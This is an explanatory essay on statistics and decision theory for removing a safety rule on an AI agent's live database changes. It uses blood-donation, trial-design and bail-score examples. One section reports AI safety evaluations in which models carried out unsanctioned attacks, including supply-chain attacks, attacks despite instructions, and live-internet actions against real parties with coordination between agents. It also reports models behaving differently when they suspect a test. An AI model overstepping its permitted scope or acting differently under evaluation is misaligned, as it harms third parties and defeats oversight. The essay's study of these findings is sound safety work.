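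The longest series is from Canada, where Canadian Blood Services' *Risk of HIV did not change with expanding eligibility criteria* covers 10.2 million donations from 2010 to 2021, a period with three progressively shorter deferrals. HIV rates did not change. The latest estimate of residual risk was 0.05 per million, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.371, so the true risk could be seven times the estimate. Only four donors had newly acquired HIV in the period examined after the deferral fell to three months.

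### Asking every donor the same questions

Several countries have since replaced the deferral with individual risk assessment, which asks all donors about recent sexual behaviour and defers those at higher risk. In the United States, AABB (2025), an association for blood banking, reported on 18,154,161 donations, split almost equally between the 15 months before the change and the 15 months after. HIV was stable overall, with slight increases among donors aged 25 to 54 and among Hispanic donors. Syphilis rose from 35.43 to 45.20 per 100,000 donations, in line with a national increase.

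One fear was that people who suspected a recent infection would give blood to get a test, which would put more donations in the window period. American researchers checked by estimating how long HIV-positive first-time donors had carried the virus. According to AABB (2025), the average time since infection had gone up since the rules loosened, which suggests that people were not donating to get tested after a recent risk.

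England changed its rule in 2021. *Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England* (Debrah, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives yearly counts that add up to 25 HIV-positive donors in 5,384,625 donations before the change and 26 in 5,276,946 after it. The number of MSM among them rose from 5 to 10, a change that was not statistically significant. Syphilis cases among MSM donors rose from 68 to 170. None of the 14 forecasting studies included a prediction for syphilis, though it is not a major danger to transfusion patients in the United Kingdom.

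In Canada, *Surveillance Report* (O'Brien, 2025) counted seven HIV-positive blood donations and one plasma donation between September 2022, when the rule changed, and the end of 2024, a similar rate to before the change. But the new questions deferred only 0.1% of donors, while 0.76% of surveyed donors had given blood when they should have been deferred. The low HIV rate therefore reflects a rule that many people did not follow.

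The starting point can differ greatly between countries. Brazil changed its rule by law in 2020, without a prior risk assessment. AABB (2025) reported that researchers found no evidence of added risk in about 1.68 million donations made at five centres before and after the change. However, they found 853 HIV-positive donors, about 51 per 100,000 donations, which is roughly 100 times the English rate. The models that Mosselmans and colleagues reviewed were all for high-income countries, and the reviewers warn against applying the results elsewhere.

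Italy's result points the other way. De Buck and colleagues report that the number of HIV-positive donors who said they had sex with men was 2.8 times as high under individual assessment as under the permanent ban. The number of donations by men before the change is missing, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from more donations.

### Partial changes and errors in the other direction

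Every country in these comparisons kept testing donated blood, and the new rules still excluded people with some recent risks. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing every safeguard. Yang, Anderson and colleagues (2016) modeled a change closer to that in *Modeling complete removal of risk assessment questions in the USA*. Their model dropped all the risk questions, including those about injecting drugs and sex work, but kept the tests. It predicted 49 more HIV-positive units a year in the United States, though Mosselmans and colleagues rate the certainty of this estimate as very low.

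Some men also gave blood despite the old bans. Of 204 men in the Australian survey by Gahan and colleagues who had given blood since 1984, 23% reported sex with another man in the 12 months before donating. The records under the ban therefore already included some of the risk it was meant to prevent, and relaxing it changed who gave blood by less than the change in the rule would suggest. Removing a rule that software always enforces would be a more abrupt change.

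The record of these models also gives the agent's owner no reason to expect forecasts to exaggerate danger. The models were about the same virus and had similar structures, so they could easily share a mistake. Another chain could leave out a dangerous step, as the agent's chain left out locked tables. PrEP could have caused such an error here too. It prevents most infections, but the rare ones that occur in people taking it can stay undetectable for longer. A model that included the fall in infections but kept the old window period would underestimate the risk per infection.

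### Simulating what would have happened

A simulator can calculate an outcome that is missing from the log. When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving test car, the log records what happened after the driver braked, but not whether the car would have hit someone otherwise. An engineer could recreate the moment before the takeover in a simulator and let the software keep driving. The result would depend on how the simulated pedestrians and drivers behaved. The engineer couldn't fully check that behaviour against the log, because the real pedestrians and drivers were reacting to a car that braked.

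The agent's owner could replay the 20,000 live requests on copies of the databases, with recorded customer traffic, and let the agent make each change directly. If no replay caused an outage, the 95% upper limit for the outage rate on the copies would be about 1 in 6,700, which is below break-even. The limit on p would also be below break-even only if the copies reproduced at least three quarters of the outages that would occur on live databases.

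To check this, the owner could replay changes known to have taken down live databases, either at this company before the rule or at other companies. If the copies reproduced 8 out of 10 such outages, the 95% interval for the share they reproduce would run from 44% to 97%, so ten past outages would be too few to show that the copies are realistic enough.

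## Running trials without the rule when the harm is rare

If the owner cannot show that the copies are realistic, the remaining way to learn p is to let the agent change some live databases without review and count the outages. This trial produces the outcomes that the log lacks, but it also exposes customers to whatever harm the rule was preventing. When that harm is rare, the trial has to be very long.

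### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes n direct changes to live databases and none causes an outage. If each change has the same probability p of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is about

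3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean changes the limit is 1.5%, and after 15,000 it is 1 in 5,000, the break-even rate. For a 99% limit the 3 becomes 4.6, and the owner needs 23,000 clean changes to reach the break-even rate. The rule of three slightly overstates the limit when there are few changes. After 10 clean changes it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

The limit means that if p were above 3/n, a clean run would have occurred less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because a probability for p requires a prior. With the owner's prior of Beta(1, 999), the probability that p is below break-even rises from 18% to 21% after 200 clean changes, and to 96% after 15,000.

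The number of clean uses depends on how bad the harm is. If an action saves b units and an accident costs L, the break-even rate is b/L, and the owner needs about 3L/b clean uses to get the limit down to it:

| Damage from one outage | Break-even harm rate | Clean uses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| 500 units | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 units | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 500,000 units | 1 in 500,000 | 1,500,000 |

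### What 15,000 uses cost

Suppose the owner exempts 1% of live requests from review. With 20,000 live requests a year, that gives 200 direct changes a year, so collecting 15,000 would take 75 years. By then, the agent would no longer be in use. Exempting 10% shortens the trial to seven and a half years. To finish in one year, the owner would have to exempt 75% of live requests, which is close to removing the rule.

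| Probability of an outage, p | Chance that 200 uses are clean | Chance that 15,000 uses are clean | Expected outages in 15,000 uses | Net result of the 15,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 99.6% | 74% | 0.3 | 13,500 units gained |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 22% | 1.5 | 7,500 units gained |
| 1 in 5,000 | 96% | 5% | 3 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | below 0.001% | 15 | 60,000 units lost |
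| 1 in 100 | 13% | below 0.001% | 150 | 735,000 units lost |

Skipping the review in 1% of uses for a year would hardly distinguish the first four rows of the table. Skipping it in all 15,000 uses would reveal an outage probability p of 1 in 1,000, but it would cause about 15 outages. Those outages would cost 75,000 units, while the skipped reviews would save 15,000.

The trial can also fail when removal is worthwhile. If p is 1 in 10,000, removing the rule gains 0.01 per request, but 15,000 uses pass without an outage only 22% of the time. The owner can continue after an outage. The upper limit on p is about 4.74/n after one outage and 6.30/n after two, so bringing it down to break-even takes 23,700 uses with one outage or 31,500 with two. A trial with at least an 80% chance of showing that a p of 1 in 10,000 is below break-even needs about 97,000 uses, which is nearly five years of live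 requests with no review at all, and allows up to 12 outages.

No arrangement of the exemptions avoids this. With n random uses, the standard error of the estimated p, as a fraction of p, is about

1/√(np),

and np is the expected number of outages. To measure p to within half its own value, the owner must expect about four outages, whether they come in one month or over 20 years. An owner who wants to pay less for the information has to make each outage cheaper or count something other than outages.

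### Exempting requests at random

Random selection should determine which requests skip review, so that there is no unmeasured confounding. An owner who picked them by hand would probably start with changes that look harmless, and the results would have the same bias as data from many accidental exceptions.

The log has to record each request's probability of exemption after any cancellations. If the program draws 1% of live requests at random and an engineer then cancels any draw that looks risky, the risky-looking requests have zero probability of a direct change, and the structural gap returns for them. If the owner lets engineers cancel exemptions, the log should mark the cancellations, and the results will cover only the requests whose exemption no engineer would cancel.

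Importance weighting gives each exempted change a weight of 100. The estimated value without the rule is 1.00 after a year of 200 changes with no outages, and 0.50 after a year with one outage. If p is 1 in 1,000, the true value is 0.90, and no possible estimate from the first year is close to it. An owner who reported the estimate without the upper limit would almost certainly mislead someone.

Like a short failure of the review system, a 1% exemption does not show the risk of requests that would arrive only after the rule is removed, or the effect of many direct changes reaching the same server within an hour. The owner could learn about both by dropping the rule for whole teams chosen at random. But changes within a team resemble each other, so a thousand changes from those teams provide less information than a thousand spread across the company.

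### Starting where an outage does little damage

Suppose an outage costs only 50 units in a database that only the company's own staff use. Then 150 uses without an outage would bring the limit down to break-even, and even if p were 1 in 10, the whole trial would lose only about 600 units. After those 150 uses, the owner could remove the rule for staff databases. The result would not apply to the databases that customers use unless the owner can defend an assumption connecting the two groups.

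The owner can also limit the damage from outages by making them reversible. Suppose the owner takes a backup before every exempted change and keeps an engineer ready to undo it, which reduces the damage per outage from 5,000 units to 100. If p is 1 in 1,000, the 15 outages expected in 15,000 uses then do 1,500 units of damage instead of 75,000, though the trial also takes up the engineer's time. The trial still measures p, provided that the engineer only repairs outages and does not prevent them. If the owner will not keep the backups and the engineer after the trial, the decision about removing the rule has to use the full 5,000 units per outage.

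If the backups and the engineer will stay, the owner is asking about a different target policy. Its break-even rate is 1 in 100, before counting their cost, and 300 clean uses would be enough. This may be the better question, since the trial would take 18 months at a 1% exemption instead of decades.

### Fixing the limits before the first outage

Before the trial, the owner should write down what counts as an outage, how many outages will end the trial, and how many uses it will include. After an outage, people will find reasons to treat it as a special case. With one outage in 15,000 uses, the upper limit for p is 1 in 3,200. If the owner excludes that outage, the limit falls to 1 in 5,000 and the trial passes.

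Extending a trial after each outage also weakens the evidence. If outages occur at the break-even rate, a trial fixed at 15,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing. If the owner instead extends the trial to 23,700 uses after one outage and to 31,500 after a second, the chance of passing at some point rises to about 9%.

A strict limit on outages reduces the loss if p is high but ends more trials in which p is low:

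| The trial stops at | Expected net loss if p is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of stopping before 15,000 uses if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The first outage | 4,000 units | 78% |
| The second outage | 8,000 units | 44% |
| The third outage | 12,000 units | 19% |
| No limit | 60,000 units | 0% |

These figures assume that the owner learns of every outage immediately. If damage takes a week to appear, the agent will keep making direct changes during that week, so each batch should be small enough that the owner could accept the damage if every change in it went wrong.

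### Widening in stages

After m clean uses, the upper limit for p is 3/m. If p is at that limit, the next m uses will cause about three outages on average. An owner who doubles the total number of uses at each stage keeps the plausible damage from each stage at about 15,000 units.

The agent would make 200 uses in each of the first two months, then 400, 800 and 1,600 in the next three, for a total of 3,200. By the fifth month, it would change 96% of live databases directly. At the full rate of about 1,670 uses a month, the total would reach 15,000 about a year after the start. If p is 1 in 100, there is an 87% chance of an outage in the first month, when few customers are exposed. If p is 1 in 1,000, there is a 4% chance of getting through all five months without an outage.

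The drawback of this speed is that the agent works without the rule for the last seven months, before the evidence is complete. If p were 1 in 3,000, which is above break-even, the first five months would still pass without an outage about a third of the time. Staging protects the owner well against large risks but poorly against those just above break-even, though these also do less harm.

### Choosing what to log next

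Several papers ask which actions a system should log so that later estimates are as accurate as possible. Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, start from an existing log and design a second batch to add to it. In each context x, they choose the new policy π₁ that minimises

Σₐ π(a | x)² E[r²(x, a)] / [(1 − α) π₀(a | x) + α π₁(a | x)],

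where r is the outcome and α is the new batch's share of all the records. If neither batch ever took an action that the target policy uses, the formula would divide by zero. The solution therefore always gives such an action some probability, which fills the gap.

Tucker and Joachims prove that if the target policy is deterministic, the best policy for collecting the new batch is the target policy itself. For the agent, this means changing every live database directly, which removes the rule in order to find out whether to remove it. The formula counts only statistical error, so it ignores the harm from an outage during the trial. Tucker and Joachims add that the new batch will usually improve results for users too, because people who test a new policy tend to expect it to beat the old one. That expectation is in doubt when the new policy removes a safety rule.

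The formula can make the trial more dangerous than the target policy. Suppose the target policy would send half of the live requests to review, p is 1 in 1,000, and a successful direct change counts as 0, a review as −1 and an outage as −5,000. Without an earlier log, the optimal probabilities are proportional to π(a | x) × √E[r²(x, a)]. The square root is 1 for a review and 158 for a direct change, so the agent would make direct changes 99.4% of the time rather than half the time.

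Douglas and colleagues describe a tradeoff between reward and coverage. A logging policy that concentrates on actions with high rewards gives less noisy estimates, but it may miss actions that the target policy would take. When the designer knows neither the target policy nor the rewards, choosing every action equally often minimises the worst possible error. The agent would then make 10,000 direct changes a year, causing about 10 outages if p is 1 in 1,000.

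Logging can be much more efficient when the designer knows more in advance. In one simulation by Douglas and colleagues, the target policy chose among the ten best of 10,000 possible recommendations. A logging policy that used rough predictions to pick ten promising items was as accurate with 1,000 records as uniform logging was with 100,000. When the designer knows both the target policy and the rewards, the optimal logging policy even yields more reward than the target policy would, because the items people stream most are also the most informative. But when the outcome is a rare harm, such as an outage recorded as 1 and no outage as 0, the same formula favours the actions most likely to cause the harm.

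The best way to allocate exemptions changes if the owner limits the expected number of outages instead of the number of exemptions. Suppose half of the live requests concern small databases, with a p of 1 in 20,000, and half concern large ones, with a p of 1 in 1,000. For a fixed number of exemptions, the variance of the overall estimate is lowest if 82% of them go to the large databases. For a fixed number of expected outages, it is lowest if the owner exempts the same share of each group. The simple 1% lottery is then already the best design, because one more expected outage in either group would reduce the variance by the same amount.

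In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) reduce the number of trials in another way. Their algorithm takes the rewards of well-documented actions from the old log and tries out only the others. They suggest identifying the well-documented actions by counting each action's records. By that count, a direct change is the agent's best-documented action, although none of the records involves a live database. An owner who used the method would therefore have to treat a direct change to a live database as a separate action.

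Even then the algorithm would be dangerous here, because it always takes the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. An untried action has a wide range of plausible rewards, so the algorithm tries it early and often. If outcomes can differ by 5,000 units and p is 1 in 1,000, the algorithm with the usual allowance for noise would make more than two million direct changes before settling on review. These designs suit recommendations, where a bad choice wastes only a moment of someone's time. The owner of a safety rule should first decide how many outages the trial may cause, and use the formulas only within that limit.

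### Combining the old log with the trial

After a year at 1%, the owner has a million requests from before the trial and a million from during it. The obvious method, which weights each record by the policy that produced it and averages over everything, is biased because it counts the direct changes missing from the old batch as zero. If p is 1 in 1,000, the expected estimate is 0.94, halfway between the old log's 0.98 and the true 0.90.

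Tucker and Joachims use the *balanced estimator*, which treats both batches as the work of one average policy:

V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / [(1 − α) π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) + α π₁(aᵢ | xᵢ)].

N is the number of records in both batches. The average probability of a direct change to a live database is 0.005, so each of the 200 exempted changes has a weight of 200, and the expected estimate is 0.90. The balanced estimator requires each action to have support in at least one batch, and its variance is never larger than that of the obvious method. It also works for a staged trial, in which the exempted share changes every month, if the log contains each month's probability.

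Pooling batches of trials cannot correct for a change in the agent. If a new version replaced the old one in June, the pooled outage rate is an estimate for a mixture of the two versions, which nobody will run. Tests of recent AI models show how much versions can differ.

### Simulated tests with the safeguards off

Developers of the most capable AI models run classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity. To find out what the models would do without these classifiers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the models with them switched off, mostly in simulations where nobody can be harmed.

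*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., September 2026) reports such a test of three OpenAI models. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a model had to solve a difficult security exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They tested whether the model would attack outside software unrelated to the exercise. Other AI models simulated every response from the internet. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns.

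GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage of an attack in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none. Many runs ended before the model had finished, so Souly and colleagues call these rates lower bounds.

The zero for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of scenarios. If that set had produced 50 runs, the upper limit on GPT-5.5's rate would be about 6%, the same as the rate observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit could be higher, because the five runs of each scenario are not independent. Fifty runs would cover only ten scenarios, and if every run of a scenario ended the same way, the limit would be 26%.

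Applying a simulated rate to the real world assumes that the simulation has the same mix of situations as real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The scenarios fail the first condition, since the instructions for generating them described which situations were likely to produce the behaviour. Small changes to a scenario also had large effects. In the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra out of bounds in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 after the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Although the 29% is useful for comparing models, we shouldn't expect the same rate in ordinary work.

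The second condition fails if a model can tell that its surroundings are simulated. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their results and believe that it may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. Recognizing a simulation can also make a model attack less. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found no attacks by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in one experiment, but the model more often wrote in its reasoning that it might be undergoing a safety test, and such remarks were generally associated with not attacking. A simulated rate can therefore be too high or too low, and we cannot use it as a bound without knowing which.

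Asking the model what it would do is no substitute for a trial either. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work on an exercise and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person who was not part of the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. When it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

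Another AISI test measured whether models could take control of a simulated company network with strong defences, not whether they stay within bounds. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 95% upper limits for their failure rates are 22% and 24%.

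Those limits apply only to that network, which differed from a real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it had no security team, real users or cloud services, that one standard protection was off, and that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most of these differences made the task easier, but AISI also noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

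### The runs with live internet access

In July 2026, some of AISI's tests reached the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models, with the developers' filters off and internet access provided so that the models could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer rejected. AISI found no resulting harm.

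| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The five other models had clean records, averaging about nine runs each. Nine clean runs give an upper limit of 28% on the rate, so these records are compatible with a rate above the 21% observed for Mythos 5.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This is interference, since one run affected later ones. AISI also says that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained effort by one agent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope, though some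 agents went outside that scope even with correct instructions. The rate for a correctly worded exercise could therefore be quite different.

Viewed as a trial without a rule, the July runs lacked some of the protections described above. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July through a general security alert. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the actions as they happened. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to restrict network access and monitor evaluations while they run.

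The September simulation grew out of this incident and others like it, and it shows how a harmful trial can make later ones safer. But it mainly tests for a kind of failure that somebody has already seen. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI considers it an open problem to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

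### Counting near-misses

A near-miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. Near-misses are more common than accidents, so a short trial can measure their rate. If every outage begins as an event of this kind, then

p = m × h,

where m is the rate of such events per use and h is the share of them that end in an outage.

Suppose that in the first 200 exempted changes, monitoring finds four that briefly blocked customers' queries without causing an outage. The estimate of m is then 1 in 50. If h, the share of such events that become outages, is 1 in 20, then p is 1 in 1,000. If h is 1 in 1,000, then p is 1 in 50,000. The trial has estimated m, but whether p is above break-even also depends on h.

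With a firm upper limit on h, counting near-misses can greatly shorten a trial. If the 200 changes produce no near-misses, the upper limit on m is 1.5%. If the owner also knows that at most 1 in 100 near-misses becomes an outage, p is below 1 in 6,700, and one year at 1% is enough where 75 would otherwise be needed. This fails if some outages happen without a near-miss first, because the owner's count doesn't cover them.

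The owner may already have near-misses in the reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers rejected 40 of the 20,000 live requests because they expected the change to take down the database. If 1 in 10 of these changes would have done so, and no approved change would have failed without the review, p is 1 in 5,000, exactly at break-even. Replaying the 40 rejected changes on realistic copies of the database would help check the 1 in 10 figure without risk to customers.

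We can learn little about h from the number of near-misses alone. Ten of AISI's July runs included unsanctioned actions, and none is known to have caused harm, so the upper limit for the share of such runs that end in harm is 26%. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on alert people, with no technical barrier to stop the agent. If the same actions were aimed at a less careful reviewer, h would be higher but the number of near-misses would be the same.

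## Deciding whether to keep the rule while its effect is unknown

A trial can leave p uncertain for years, and in the meantime the owner has to decide whether to keep the rule. Suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 0 and c. Removing the rule then changes the value per request by between 0.02 − 100c and 0.02. If c is no higher than the break-even rate of 1 in 5,000, removal loses nothing on average. If c is higher, the choice depends on how the owner treats the uncertainty.

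The owner can also exempt a random share f of live requests from review. The value then changes by f × (0.02 − 100p), where f = 0 means keeping the rule and f = 1 means removing it.

### The best worst case

The most cautious method, *maximin*, compares options by their worst possible outcomes. The effect of an exemption falls as p rises, so the worst outcome occurs at p = c:

f × (0.02 − 100c).

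If c is above 1/5,000, the bracket is negative and any exemption makes the worst outcome worse. The best choice is then f = 0, so the owner keeps the whole rule.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this approach in the 1940s. It is appealing because it guarantees a minimum without requiring a probability for p, which the owner may be unable to justify. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1989 result by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who showed that a version of maximin is equivalent to having preferences that meet some standard conditions and include an aversion to uncertainty.

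The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores how much the owner gives up by keeping the rule. With a cap of 1 in 4,900, removing the rule could gain 0.02 per request or lose 0.0004, yet an owner following maximin would still keep the rule.

### The smallest regret

Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing options by their *regret*, the difference between an option's outcome and the best outcome available to someone who knew p. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

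If p is below break-even, the best option is removal. An owner who exempts a share f misses (1 − f)(0.02 − 100p), which is largest at p = 0. If p is above break-even, the best option is the rule, and the owner loses f(100p − 0.02), which is largest at p = c. The two largest regrets are

0.02(1 − f) and f(100c − 0.02).

If the owner must either keep the rule or remove it entirely, the largest possible regret is 0.02 for keeping it and 100c − 0.02 for removing it. To minimize the largest possible regret, the owner keeps the rule when the cap c is above 1/2,500 and removes it when c is below that.

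If partial removal is possible, raising f reduces the first regret and increases the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which gives

f = 0.0002 / c,

the break-even rate divided by the cap. With a cap of 1/1,000, the owner exempts 20% of live requests:

| Choice | Effect if p = 0 | Effect if p = 1/1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
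| Exempt 20% | 0.004 gained | 0.016 lost | 0.016 |
| Remove the rule | 0.020 gained | 0.080 lost | 0.080 |

If p is at the cap, the exempted requests cause 20,000 × f × c = 4 outages a year on average. This number is the same for every cap above break-even, because a higher cap leads to fewer exemptions.

Manski, the economist who developed the simplest bounds, defends minimax regret because it counts missed benefits as well as damage. He also favours applying a new policy to only some cases at first, since this limits the possible error and produces evidence.

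One weakness of minimizing the largest regret is that adding an option the owner would reject can change the owner's choice. Suppose the cap is 1 in 3,000 and the choice is all or nothing. The largest regret is 0.020 for keeping the rule and 0.013 for removing it, so the owner removes it. A supplier then offers a contract that would leave the owner 0.01 better off than keeping the rule if p is at the cap, but 0.05 worse off if p is zero. The contract's largest regret is 0.07, so the owner rejects it. But with the contract available, the largest regret of removing the rule rises to 0.023, which is more than the 0.020 for keeping it, so the owner now keeps the rule.

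### Expected value

The third method requires a prior for p. The effect of removal is linear in p, so only the prior's mean matters, and the owner removes the rule if that mean is below 1/5,000. Exempting only some requests is never better than both keeping the rule and removing it entirely, unless the owner also counts the value of what they would learn from the exempted requests.

Savage gave this method its best-known defence in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned a probability to every unknown and maximised expected utility. His proof does not show which probabilities to assign. If p is capped at 1 in 1,000, an owner who considers every value up to the cap equally likely has a mean for p of 1 in 2,000 and keeps the rule. An owner who considers every order of magnitude between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000 equally likely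 has a mean of about 1 in 9,200 and removes it.

The mean can also be above break-even when p is probably far below it. If an owner is 95% sure that direct changes never fail, but thinks there is a 5% chance that 1 in 100 does, the mean is 1 in 2,000. Removing the rule would then lose 0.03 per request on average, although it would probably gain 0.02.

| Cap on p | Best worst case | Minimax regret, all or nothing | Minimax regret, share exempted | Expected value, all p up to the cap equally likely |
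|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | remove | remove | 100% | remove |
| 1 in 3,000 | keep | remove | 60% | remove |
| 1 in 1,000 | keep | keep | 20% | keep |
| 1 in 50 | keep | keep | 1% | keep |
| None | keep | keep | 0.02% | keep |

The all-or-nothing regret column matches the last column because the effect is linear from zero to the cap. The loss at the cap is therefore larger than the gain at zero exactly when the effect midway between zero and the cap is negative.

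### A risk score for judges in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied worst-case choice to a real rule with no exceptions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges use a formula called the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whether an arrested person can go home before trial without paying cash bail. The formula uses eight facts about the person's age, charges and criminal history to produce three scores. Two of them, each from 1 to 6, rate the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing any new crime. The third is a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime, assigned to anyone with at least 4 points on a scale that reached 6 in the data. A flagged person automatically gets a recommendation for cash bail and the closest supervision.

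The researchers had data from an experiment with one judge and 1,891 first arrests. The judge received the scores and recommendations in 948 randomly chosen cases, but not in the rest.

Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the effect of showing the judge the existing scores, but the formula behind those scores was never randomised. Someone with 5 points always had a flag, so the judge saw either a flag or no assessment at all. No judge saw an assessment that reported 5 points' worth of history without a flag, so there is no record of what the judge would have done in that case, or what the person would have gone on to do. The effect of any other scoring rule therefore cannot be estimated from these data alone.

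To fill the gap, Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that the effect of showing the assessment changes only gradually with the number of points. They made this assumption about the effect rather than the crime rate because effects often vary less between people than outcomes do. They could do so because the group without scores provided a comparison at every number of points.

They then looked for the rule with the largest worst-case improvement over the existing one. The existing rule is always a candidate, and its improvement over itself is zero, so the chosen rule cannot be worse than the existing one if the assumptions hold, apart from sampling error. They used 80% confidence intervals to allow for that error.

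Whether to keep the rule depends on how bad a violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues left this judgment to policymakers and the affected communities. They counted a flag as a loss of 1 and a new violent crime as a loss of u, and calculated the best threshold for values of u from 1 to 20.

- With u up to 7, the threshold could rise from 4 points to at least 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. This held even when the effect could change ten times as fast with each point as the estimates suggested.
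- With larger values of u, the answer depended on how fast the effect could change. If it could change three times as fast as the estimates suggested, the threshold went back to 4 once u reached 13.

Such a large change was possible because showing the assessment had no meaningful effect on violent crime except among people with 6 points. Showing it made the judge over 30 percentage points more likely to require cash bail for people with more than 4 points, but without a matching fall in violence among those with exactly 5.

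The data were much less useful for making the rule stricter. The estimated effect changed by at most 1.6 percentage points between adjacent point totals without a flag, but with a flag it jumped by 43.3 percentage points between totals of 5 and 6. The assumption therefore placed almost no limit on what a flag might do to someone with fewer than 4 points.

In a second analysis, the researchers kept the threshold and changed how many points each fact was worth. When they counted a violent crime as no worse than a flag, the best rule never flagged anyone. When they counted it as somewhat worse, the best rule gave less weight than the original to past violent convictions and to a violent current charge. When they counted it as at least 14 times as bad, the best rule was the original one. This analysis assumed that the effects of the separate facts add up, and the researchers found some evidence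 that they do not.

The data contained too little information to justify changing the other two scores. Each has six levels, and some facts never occur together with some levels. Some of the groups relevant to the table that combines the scores into a bail recommendation were also tiny. Only three people with a score of 3 for new crime were recommended for cash bail. With any allowance for sampling error, the analysis recommended keeping the existing table.

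The study shows that worst-case choice can support loosening a rule if there is evidence from nearby cases and the harm is not too much worse than the burden of the rule. The agent's owner has a cost ratio of 5,000, far above the highest ratio in the study. The guarantee also depends on the smoothness assumption and on who chooses u, since an arrested person might choose a very different number from a possible victim.

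### Policies with a limit on risk

Other recent methods set a separate limit on harm. Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, consider treatments with serious side effects, which do nothing but harm to patients who get no benefit. In their example, 80% of untreated patients do badly at any age. Among treated patients, the share rises from none at age 30 to half at age 80. Treating everyone gives the best overall results, but half of the treated 80-year-olds suffer the side effects for nothing. Ek and Zachariah look for the policy with the best results among those that keep

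Pr(no benefit | treated) ≤ τ

with high probability, where τ is the highest share that the decision-maker will tolerate. Their method allows for unrecorded factors that influenced who received treatment, up to a strength that the analyst chooses. In a simulation with such a factor, the limit failed when they assumed that there was none, and held when they allowed for its actual strength.

That method does not work on the agent's log, because it divides by the estimated probability of the action and the log contains no cases in which the action occurred. The owner could still set a limit, τ, and permit direct changes only if the cap on p is at most τ. If τ is the break-even rate, this is the same as the worst-case choice.

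A limit on the average outage rate can permit a much higher rate in one group of changes. Without the rule, the agent would change every database directly, and only 2% of those changes would involve live databases. The outage rate among all direct changes would be p/50, so limiting that rate to 1 in 5,000 would allow p to be as high as 1 in 100, 50 times the break-even rate. Ek and Zachariah recommend applying the limit separately to groups whose risks differ greatly.

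Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, address a similar problem in online services, where a company wants to improve one outcome without worsening certain "guardrail" outcomes. For the agent, the guardrail outcome would be outages. A strict guardrail would forbid removing the rule at any p above zero, so the owner would have to decide how many extra outages to tolerate.

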